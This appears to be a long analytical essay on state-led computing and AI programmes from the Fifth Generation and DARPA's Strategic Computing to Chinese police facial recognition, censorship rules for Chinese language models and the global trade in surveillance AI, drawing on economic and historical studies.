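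Historians disagree about what MITI wanted from the project. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, treats it as a source of lessons for today's rivalry between the United States and China, and elsewhere describes it as the first large national AI project free from both military influence and the profit motive. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, calls it an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. Both descriptions have some support. The committee planned no products and MITI invited foreign researchers to join, but MITI's job was to strengthen Japanese industry, and the engineers went back to their companies after a few years. National pride and independence were also factors. *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), a draft review of an American book on the project, notes that many people, including many Japanese, thought the country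 relied too much on imported science.

### The American Strategic Computing Initiative

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993 under the Strategic Computing Initiative. The fullest history of the programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding. Roland and Shiman never got complete access to the agency's files, so they relied heavily on interviews and on papers from former officials' attics and garages.

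The official aim, set out in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), was a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. DARPA promised a demonstration for each of the armed services:

- The autonomous land vehicle would drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back.
- The pilot's associate would help a fighter pilot with navigation, communication and tactics.
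- The battle management system would estimate where enemy ships were, suggest attacks, simulate the results and draft the orders.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied rules 50 to 100 times a second.

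Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and devised the programme, had little interest in committing it to build vehicles. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he asked for money for chips, computer design and AI, and left most of the military uses for later. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, knew from talking to members of Congress that they would want a visible payoff. The next draft, from May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival to beat. By October the official plan had reversed Kahn's reasoning, so that military applications would determine what kind of AI the researchers developed, and the AI would determine the computers and chips.

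The results matched Kahn's expectations better than Cooper's. The navy received two planning systems and used them. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's associate, although researchers at Carnegie Mellon University went on developing self-driving vehicles. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, while computer vision and general-purpose expert systems fell well short of theirs. A logistics program that DARPA added during the initiative helped to move supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and some people said it repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI. By the late 1980s, DARPA was turning from machine intelligence to fast numerical computing. The initiative ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked what had become of the original goal.

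### Britain's Alvey Programme

In October 1981 a British delegation of academics, civil servants and business people went to Tokyo for the opening conference of Japan's Fifth Generation programme and explored a partnership. Ministers chose a national programme instead, on the advice of a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million. Industry contributed £150 million, and the rest came from the trade department, the defence ministry and the Science and Engineering Research Council.

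Britain's Alvey programme paid for joint projects between companies and universities on chips, software engineering, expert systems and making computers easier to use. Its managers did not promise a reasoning machine or a robot vehicle. The projects got rival firms used to working together, but they did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies that had lent engineers to Japan's ICOT, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

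### Why three allies wanted different things

Japan's alliance with the United States probably explains part of the contrast. Japan's post-war constitution renounces war, American forces helped to defend the country, and its governments kept military spending close to 1 per cent of national output. Japan therefore had no military customer for computers nearly as large as the Pentagon. The United States was protecting much of the world, and Ronald Reagan's military build-up provided plenty of new money for any research that officials could link to defence.

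That last condition suggests a second reason, which has more to do with domestic institutions. In Japan, MITI had guided industry for decades and could openly run a civilian project. American politicians distrusted "industrial policy", or government support for chosen industries, and the Pentagon was one of the few agencies that could provide it without saying so. Roland and Shiman found that DARPA respected the line between military and civilian technology in principle but largely ignored it in practice. Its officials could get into trouble when their support for civilian industry became too obvious. In 1990 DARPA's director, Craig Fields, put agency money into an American firm that was also talking to Japanese investors. Competitors complained, and the administration of George H. W. Bush, which opposed government favouring particular companies or industries, removed Fields.

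The two programmes had different official goals, but Kahn and the MITI committee both wanted parallel computers that could reason, and both hoped that useful products would follow. Officials in each country described this research in terms that would get it funded. The difference in official goals still had consequences, because DARPA then had to hire contractors to build the vehicle Cooper had promised.

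The condition of each country's firms also affected what its government wanted. Japanese manufacturers were strong in memory chips, but their large computers had to run software written for IBM machines, so an American company largely set the direction of their work. In 1982, the year the Fifth Generation began, the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy stolen IBM secrets. A new kind of computer offered Japanese firms a way to stop following IBM. British firms were weaker, and ministers mainly wanted them to survive.

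### The fear of Japan

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take over AI, a technology that Americans had invented. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to look at what the Japanese had done to American carmakers, and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million the agency had requested for the first year.

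Some of this alarm was reasonable. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about ten years, and nobody in 1983 could know that logic programming would take the project away from what computer buyers wanted. But memory chips were an established product that Japanese firms made better and more cheaply, while the Fifth Generation was a research project with no product.

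The officials who used the argument were also less frightened than they let on. Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see the project and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later told Roland and Shiman that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" and admitted that he had made the trip to collect material for Congress. This is one official's recollection years later, but the drafts of the plan support it, since Cooper and Kahn swapped Japan for the Soviet Union without changing much of the research.

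Their figures for Japanese spending were also wrong. Kahn wrote in 1982 that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI. In the end MITI spent well under half of the $1 billion that DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, which came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. Over the decade the American lead in AI and software engineering grew. Roland and Shiman give some of the credit to Strategic Computing and some to the chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry, whose computer graphics set the world standard.

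Garvey argues that governments across the developed world believed the American experts' warnings and funded their own AI projects. British ministers used the Japanese project to justify Alvey, the European Community started a joint research programme called ESPRIT, and Sweden founded a computer science institute partly in response to ICOT. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) argues that American officials setting policy towards Japan in the 1980s and 1990s treated the wrong technologies as strategic and overlooked some of the right ones, which led to ineffective industrial policies and a distorted view of who was ahead.

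Many of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Feigenbaum had long received DARPA money, and university laboratories expected to share in the new budget. The same people later strongly influenced how the episode was remembered. Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI researchers have written most of the field's history, usually from an American point of view. The Fifth Generation is seen as a failure partly because it did not fulfil a promise Americans had made on MITI's behalf, to conquer the computer industry. Judged by the committee's own targets, it was a moderate technical success, though few people could use it. Models of technology races usually take each side's view of its rival as given, but here officials were shaping that view to win money.

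### Why the Soviet network failed

Soviet planners had a more obvious use for computers than anyone in the West, because they were trying to set output and prices for an entire economy. In October 1961 a group of mathematicians, economists and engineers proposed a countrywide network of computer centres to process economic data and recommend improvements. These scientists also saw computer modelling as a way to escape the rigid science of the Stalin years, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, suggested putting the centres underground, where they could serve the economy in peacetime and the armed forces in war. The military refused to combine civilian and military uses. Kitov, who had also criticised the defence ministry for its slowness with computers, lost a senior post and his party membership.

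Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, developed the idea into a system known by its Russian initials as OGAS. A main centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 regional centres, which would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved only a much smaller version of the plan. Ministries then installed their own computer centres, many of which could not exchange data with one another.

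Glushkov's opponents had institutional reasons to resist OGAS, whatever they thought of computers. Whoever ran it could have seen every other ministry's accounts, so the finance ministry and the central statistical office each had a reason to keep the other from controlling it. Factory managers, who commonly understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets, had little to gain from accurate reporting. Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) follows the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies". Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* reverses the usual Cold War contrast, arguing that the Americans built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with well-managed public money and cooperative researchers, while Soviet institutions competed like rival firms.

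The comparison with ARPANET is not quite fair, because in 1969 ARPANET linked only a handful of research sites and its builders were not trying to manage an economy. The design of OGAS was also a problem. Times Higher Education's review of *How Not to Network a Nation* describes OGAS as complex, multi-tiered and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the American network, which could route messages around a broken link.

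The Soviet armed forces had computer networks for air and missile defence under the same party and the same embargo as Glushkov, so neither one-party rule nor the embargo can have made a network impossible. But each military network had one owner, whereas Glushkov's OGAS needed dozens of ministries to give up information that they used to protect themselves. Central planning therefore seems to have been the main obstacle. One-party rule made the problem worse, because nobody outside the government could take up the project or publicly shame the ministries that blocked it.

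### Copying IBM under embargo

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government and its Eastern European allies decided to base a common family of computers, the Unified System, on IBM's System/360. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and by the time the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, it had moved on to its next series. Some leading Soviet engineers objected to the decision. The Soviet Union had its own fast scientific computer, Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which was only a few years old, and the British company ICL had shown interest in working with the Soviet government on a different range.

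The embargo was an important reason for copying. From 1949 most NATO members, later joined by Japan, coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Any member could block an exception, and the United States often did. Soviet buyers could get some Western computers, but not enough of the best ones to equip an economy. However, they could obtain IBM's software without a licence and run it if they had compatible machines.

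Software made IBM's design attractive even without an embargo. Soviet factories were making various incompatible computers with few useful programs, because the plan rewarded them for delivering machines and not for helping customers afterwards. A copy of the System/360 came with thousands of programs already written and tested. Fujitsu and Hitachi, in a democracy allied with the United States, made IBM-compatible computers for the same reason, so communist rule can't be the main explanation for following IBM. It probably does explain why the bloc committed so much of its industry to one decision. Japanese firms competed to improve on IBM's machines and sold theirs abroad, while the Soviet ministries' customers had no other supplier.

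### When Washington refused to sell

An alliance with the United States did not guarantee access to American computers. In the mid-1960s France's atomic energy commission wanted powerful machines from the American company Control Data, partly to design a hydrogen bomb. The US government opposed an independent French nuclear force and held up the export licences, even though France was then a member of NATO. General Electric, another American company, took control of France's leading computer maker, Machines Bull, in 1964. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, which created a national computer company, CII, and a public research institute.

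France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 despite the refusal. The refusal changed French computing policy but did not make France independent of American companies. CII began by selling machines based on an American company's designs, and in the mid-1970s a new government merged it with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to the firm whose loss had worried de Gaulle. The research institute lasted longer and still exists as Inria. In the 1970s its engineers built a network called Cyclades, which influenced the design of the internet.

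In the mid-1980s, Indian scientists asked to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers in the world. India was a democracy, but it had no defence pact with the United States, had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, and had tested a nuclear device in 1974. American officials worried about nuclear research and Soviet access, and would license only a smaller model, for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded a centre for advanced computing and gave it three years to produce a supercomputer. The centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers avoided having to make an advanced processor by linking dozens of transputers, British chips made for parallel computing that anyone in India could buy.

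The United States refused to sell India a finished machine, so India built one from parts that were still on sale. American controls now cover the advanced chips themselves, which makes this approach much harder.

China's 863 Programme began with a letter to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986. In it, four senior scientists from the weapons and space programmes described Reagan's plan for missile defence and Europe's new research schemes, and warned that China would fall further behind. Deng approved a programme in seven fields, from biotechnology and lasers to computing. The computing group at first took the Fifth Generation as a model. Around 1990 its researchers gave up on specialised reasoning machines and turned, like the Indians, to parallel computers made from commercial chips. They finished the first computer in their Dawning series in 1993. They could learn from MITI's mistake because ICOT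 had published its work openly.

### How the three explanations fare

Political systems do not explain the programmes' goals well. The three democracies that started programmes in the early 1980s had military, civilian and mixed aims, while the Soviet scientists behind OGAS mostly wanted a more efficient economy. Selectorate theory, which holds that leaders spend according to how many supporters they need, can fit nearly all of these goals because it counts both national security and growth as public goods, so the cases are a weak test of it. The political system had a clearer effect on what critics could do. When DARPA announced its plan, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility publicly attacked it as a project to build "killer robots". The group's members kept their jobs, while the Soviet critic Kitov lost his.

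Foreign threats and dependence explain more about which countries built their own computers. France, India, China and the Soviet bloc had little else in common, but all of them faced American restrictions and each started a national programme. France is the most telling case, because the United States refused to sell it computers despite their alliance. This is what we would expect from Farrell and Newman's argument about choke points, and it counts against the simpler idea that allies can rely on their protector for technology. However, the evidence has a selection problem, because countries that were refused American computers and did nothing left no programme for historians to study, and most poor countries had no realistic way to respond. Refusal also wasn't necessary, since Japan and Britain funded their own research even though they could buy nearly any American machine they wanted.

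The alliance explanation fits the race scare less well. If governments mainly worry about military enemies, American legislators should not have been so alarmed by a civilian project in Japan, which hosted American bases. They were thinking about competition in cars and memory chips, and treated an ally's industry as a threat even during the Cold War.

Economic conditions are the best guide to what the engineers ended up building. Japanese and Soviet manufacturers both followed IBM, and the French and Indian programmes both relied on foreign designs or parts. The Indian and Chinese teams did well with ordinary chips after ICOT's special hardware had lost its advantage. Japan also provides some support for Ding's view that the spread of skills matters more than a single outstanding invention, since about 30 of the project's researchers had moved to major universities by the end. But economic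 conditions alone do not explain why the Americans put their AI money into a robot scout for the army while the Japanese put theirs into a machine for proving theorems. Those choices also depended on which officials controlled the budget and what they could persuade their legislators to pay for.

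## Whether the demand for political control produces better AI

Economists have long expected autocracies to be poor at invention. People have less reason to build something new if the ruler can take it from them, and rulers have reason to block changes that threaten their position. AI might be an exception, since autocrats can use it to stay in power and will pay for it. But political control also means censorship, which gives companies the extra problem of stopping their chatbots from discussing politics. There is good evidence that the demand for control has sped up facial recognition. The evidence is much thinner for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

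### Unrest, police contracts and software

The main study is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). Its title refers to a loop in which AI helps to keep an autocracy in power while the autocracy's purchases help AI firms to develop new products. To test this on facial recognition in China, the economists combined three kinds of records:

- For unrest, they used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.
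- For purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between security agencies, mainly the police, and facial-recognition firms. One of these, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.
- For innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that firms registered with the industry ministry. A neural network sorted these products by likely customer, with a median accuracy of 72 per cent.

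Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. About 18 more incidents in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) in one quarter went with roughly 0.7 more police contracts in the next, when the average was 1.7. In standardized terms, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in contracts.

This alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more strikes and more money for software. The economists therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had nothing to do with a city's prospects. When protests were breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm could affect whether people in a particular city joined in, but it gave the police no separate reason to buy software. The economists used a statistical program to find the combinations of 18 weather measurements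 that best predicted unrest, then checked whether the predicted unrest led to purchases. It did, even after they allowed for the weather's effects on local income and tax revenue.

The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but that is probably too high. The estimate depends partly on how the program randomly divides the data. Over 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the estimate from the simple comparison.

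Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of recruits desk jobs. They were therefore probably not buying the software just for show.

Police tended to buy the software where there had already been unrest, which makes it harder to tell whether it worked. The economists used the weather again, this time to compare how much unrest rose in weather that favored protests, across places with different amounts of police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

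I would trust this result less than the one about purchases.

The result fell just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions. Nobody controls the weather, but people do decide how much AI a police force owns, so forces that bought a lot of it may also have done other things to prevent protests. The unrest figures also come from news reports, so police who got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. The economists answer that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats all show the same pattern even though some are more sensitive than others.

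To study the other half of the loop, they followed firms before and after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Over the next two years, a firm registered about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Three or four of these were for governments and about five were for commercial customers. Before winning a contract, these firms had not been increasing their output faster than others, so the police were probably not just picking the fastest-growing ones. Police contractors also registered nearly ten more products than firms with contracts from other agencies in equally restless places. But that gap shrank to about four once the economists allowed for firm size and contract value, and it was then clear only in the version of the analysis based on the weather.

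The number of products is a weak measure of their quality, and the economists describe most of the products as small inventions. Still, Chinese firms held the top four places in the US government's accuracy ranking for facial recognition when the paper came out, and police contracts made firms more likely to start exporting.

Police contracts signed after a quiet quarter also led firms to produce more commercial software, though perhaps a little less than contracts signed after unrest. Fear of unrest therefore seems to help firms mainly by making the police buy more. A democracy that spent as much on the same software might get a similar result, and the economists compare the Chinese case with DARPA's support for the technology behind the internet. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

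### Why police data help firms with other customers

A companion paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), explains how a police contract can lead to software for shops. Facial-recognition firms need many pictures of the same faces from different angles, and police street cameras record exactly that. A firm that processes the footage for the police can train an algorithm on it, then use the algorithm again in a product for retailers. In simplified notation, a firm in the paper's model makes commercial products *C* and government products *G*:

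*C* = *F*(*D*, *P*, *S*, *n*₁)

*G* = *H*(*D*, *P*, *S*, *n*₂)

*D* is government data, *P* is private data, and *S* is anything else both kinds of product can share, such as software for managing large data sets. *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the engineers and equipment working on each kind. *D* appears in both equations because a firm can use the same data twice, but an engineer working for the police can't work for a shop at the same time. More government data therefore raises *C* directly, while the police work may lower it by taking staff away from *n*₁. In the model, either effect could be larger.

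The economists compared firms that won their first police contract in prefectures with more cameras per person than the median with firms that won theirs in prefectures with fewer. Both groups had police money and police connections, so a difference between them probably came from the data. Over three years, firms in the camera-rich prefectures made 1.9 more commercial products (20 per cent) and 2.9 more government ones (52 per cent). The result held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and also for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, which had less to gain in reputation from another. However, the number of cameras is only a proxy for data and doesn't show how much footage each firm received or could keep.

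The same demand could also hold back other kinds of AI. The 2021 version of the companion paper warned that surveillance states may distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. *AI-tocracy* found no harm to facial-recognition firms without contracts, but it did not cover other fields, so it would have missed any effect if the police contracts drew engineers away from medical software, for example.

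### Do the findings carry over to language models?

Police video is valuable to developers because hardly anyone else has it. But language models learn mostly from web pages, books and computer code, which companies can collect without a police contract. Police reports and court files might improve a model for detectives, but would probably add little to one that writes software. Developers also have plenty of customers besides the police. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026.

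The closest parallel to facial recognition is AI for minority languages. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to analyse public opinion in them. The market is too small to justify the cost of better models. The Chinese government is therefore backing models for these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people communicate in them. In this small part of the field, the government's desire for control has led it to fund technology that the market would not.

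Chinese law also creates a market for AI censorship. Online companies must remove banned content, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms AI systems that do this. The three companies might reuse what they learn in other products, as the facial-recognition firms did, but Ryan and colleagues do not measure whether they do.

### China's rules for generative AI

Rulers who want control also have reasons to restrict language models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), an introduction to the French translation, describes a party worried above all about losing political control. As Cowhig recounts, the ministry warned that AI could produce persuasive, human-sounding messages so cheaply that they might threaten the party's leadership. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's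 death sentence*, a comment from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, argues that autocracies face disruption from AI as well as opportunities.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing, so the process evidently doesn't stop most products from reaching the public. The regulator also checks on companies after release. Following a campaign between April and July 2025, it reported that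 the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their political filters.

A national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical requirements for applying these principles. According to Ryan and colleagues, developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. They must then test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

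### How much Chinese models censor

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

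Chinese models also refused far more often than American models when the questions were in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Both findings make it less likely that Chinese models avoid these subjects simply because the Chinese internet contains little about them. The version of ChatGLM in the study may have refused so rarely because it came out before the 2023 rules, but one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu think the rules are probably an important cause, but note that their comparison can't prove it.

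Chinese models censor by deflecting as well as by refusing. They send the user to official channels, for example, or hedge until the answer is useless. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that they deflected in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more open than they are.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested chatbots with questions about political figures and found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. This fits the idea that autocracies make their developers avoid politics, but some of the refusals the study counted were replies that the model did not know the person.

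### What censorship costs in capability

None of these studies measures whether the rules make a model worse at mathematics, programming or medicine. There are reasons to expect any harm to be small. Most textbooks, scientific papers and computer code would pass the political checks, so developers can still train on them. A model may also understand a subject that it won't discuss. When *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* asked Chinese models to judge whether texts might mobilise people, three were willing to answer, and they correctly separated political criticism from calls to coordinate in nearly every case. That skill is useful to a censor, and it suggests that the developers had not removed the models' understanding of politics.

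American companies also train models on Chinese text, so Chinese state control of the media may affect their models as well as Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* paper that examined more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, as part of a study of Chinese media. The evidence suggests that this influence may exist, but does not show that the Chinese government intended it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of such bias in every model it tested.

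The performance of Chinese models in 2026 also makes it unlikely that political control weakens them much. They trail the leading American models by only some months, and American restrictions on chips could explain much of that gap. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* reached a similar view of an earlier generation, whose best models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Political control could still cause smaller delays that are hard to detect from outside, such as several weeks lost to filtering and testing. The models' success also doesn't show that political control helped, since Chinese companies may have built good models for ordinary customers and treated the political rules as a condition of operating in China.

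### What police, censors and courts do with AI

The police are interested in newer kinds of AI, but much of the public evidence concerns what companies offer and what agencies order. At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, firms advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", as Albee Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. The advertising doesn't show that any police force bought the cameras, let alone that the cameras can read motives.

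Contracts are better evidence. The *Financial Times* examined more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people familiar with the contracts. According to a summary by OODA Loop, the newspaper found that local governments across China were installing new AI surveillance systems as the central government pushed for "predictive policing", the use of data to anticipate crime or unrest. According to China Media Project (2026), such systems are meant to combine data from sources including street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports. Based on the interviews, some of this equipment is probably in place, but neither account shows how often officers act on its predictions or how often the predictions are right.

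Zhang Tong (2026) reported in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that researchers linked to law enforcement had collected material from hidden websites and developed their own AI to classify what was sensitive or illegal. The system exists, though as a research project rather than a routine police tool.

Online censorship is the clearest case of everyday use. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgments. In the courts, the government is pushing judges to use AI for routine paperwork and for recommending judgments and sentences, but this official encouragement isn't evidence of how often judges follow the recommendations. Some tools for monitoring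 minority languages are in testing, and others are still in development. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) question the common assumption that AI surveillance is ready to enforce China's new law on ethnic unity, which reaches into classrooms and homes.

Better software may not solve the security agencies' organisational problems either. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) finds that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. It calls AI a "workaround, not a restructuring", and warns that it may create new vulnerabilities. Like the Soviet network OGAS, a system that combines police, court and social-service records depends on agencies being willing to share information.

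### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For facial recognition, the most useful next step would be to repeat *AI-tocracy* in a democracy with large police contracts. If firms there developed as much commercial software after each contract as firms in China did, the amount a government buys would matter more than its political system. It would also help to know what the contracts let firms keep, because a supplier that must leave all its data on police computers can't reuse it for other customers.

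A developer could fairly easily test whether censorship makes a model worse by training the same small model twice, once on text filtered to the Chinese standard and once on the unfiltered text, and comparing the two on mathematics, programming and law. The possible benefit of police contracts is harder to measure, but economists could link contracts since 2023 to developers' later products and test scores, then compare police suppliers with similar companies that sold to hospitals or banks. If the police suppliers improved faster at tasks unrelated to policing, the loop that *AI-tocracy* describes would extend to language models.

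To find out whether the newer systems prevent unrest, researchers would need a count of protests that does not depend on news reports, and police records of what officers did after each alert. Those police records are not public, although Chinese procurement notices often are.

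## Whether democracies build and buy the same surveillance tools

Chinese facial-recognition firms that won police contracts at home became more likely to export. Their foreign customers include democracies and American allies, so trade is a useful test of whether political systems or alliances better explain who buys. If political systems matter, autocracies and weak democracies should buy more, especially in years of unrest, and if alliances matter, countries under American protection should avoid Chinese suppliers.

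### Who sells to whom

Beraja and colleagues started their list of 1,636 deals with 1,300 sources that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had collected for an index of AI surveillance. Only 313 of these sources described an actual deal. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in Feldstein's sources. Because Carnegie's interest in "surveillance states" might have skewed the selection, they did the same for 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year from each text, and a person checked every entry.

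China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together they accounted for less than a third of the total. Germany had 124 deals for smart-city systems, compared with China's 158.

The economists then tested whether an exporter favoured certain political systems. For each possible customer, they recorded whether it bought anything at all from that exporter, in surveillance AI and in each of the other frontier technologies. In simplified notation:

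*trade* = β₀ + β₁ · *regime* + β₂ · *AI* + β₃ · (*regime* × *AI*) + controls

*regime* is 1 for an autocracy or weak democracy and 0 for a mature democracy. *AI* is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for other frontier technology, such as robots. β₁ measures how much more or less often autocracies and weak democracies buy other frontier technology than mature democracies do, and β₃ measures how that difference changes when the product is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the seller.

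β₃, which measures the lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, was about 22 percentage points for Chinese exports. For American exports it was -1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. China's other frontier exports showed no such lean. The 22-point estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 2 to 42 points, and with controls for legal system and religion it is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

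The contrast between American and Chinese exports predates the limits that IBM, Microsoft and Google have placed on sales of this kind, so those policies probably did not produce it. The first of them dates from 2018. In earlier deals the Chinese pattern was similar, though weaker, and American exports leaned more towards mature democracies than they did after the restrictions.

None of this means that China sells mainly to autocracies. Its deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and everyone else. (An earlier draft put the share going to autocracies and weak democracies at 44 per cent for China and 24 per cent for the United States.)

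### Do allies buy from allies?

The main analysis does not control for defence pacts. Many mature democracies are American allies and most autocracies are not, so some of the 22 points could reflect diplomacy rather than regime type. The closest substitute is foreign aid. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the result for regime type. The aid result is a little surprising because *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) argued that soft loans helped Chinese companies sell to countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda.

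Some individual purchases count against a strict version of the alliance explanation. Huawei's website advertised safe-city projects in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, all members of NATO. Marseille hired another Chinese company, ZTE, in 2016 to help build a network of nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a demonstration system in 2017. But these deals came before the United States pressed its allies to remove Huawei from their phone networks, and French cities might choose differently today.

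Rich buyers also spread their orders across several countries. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that Saudi Arabia hired Huawei for safe-city projects, bought facial-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE, and had Google and Microsoft oversee its cloud servers. A government that fears depending on any one country has good reason to do this, whatever its political system.

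### Purchases in years of unrest

The timing of purchases is better evidence for the political explanation. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI, or in imports of other frontier technology from China. But Chinese arms sales followed the same pattern, as one would expect if governments were buying whatever might help them keep control.

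The increase appears only in the year of the unrest, not in the two years before or after. This makes it unlikely that governments were buying ahead of expected unrest. But annual data can't show which came first within a year, so a contract signed in March would be matched with a protest that October. The count of unrest is also broad, covering threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as demonstrations.

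Countries that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to hold less fair elections by the end of the period. The same was true of countries that imported it from the United States, though that result is statistically noisier, so the seller's nationality may not matter much. The economists suggest that a government becoming more repressive will probably buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, and they do not claim that the cameras caused the decline.

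### Why another study found no difference

In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan concluded that China and the United States each sell AI to both authoritarian and democratic countries. They were testing the common claim that authoritarian countries import AI from China and democratic ones import it from the United States.

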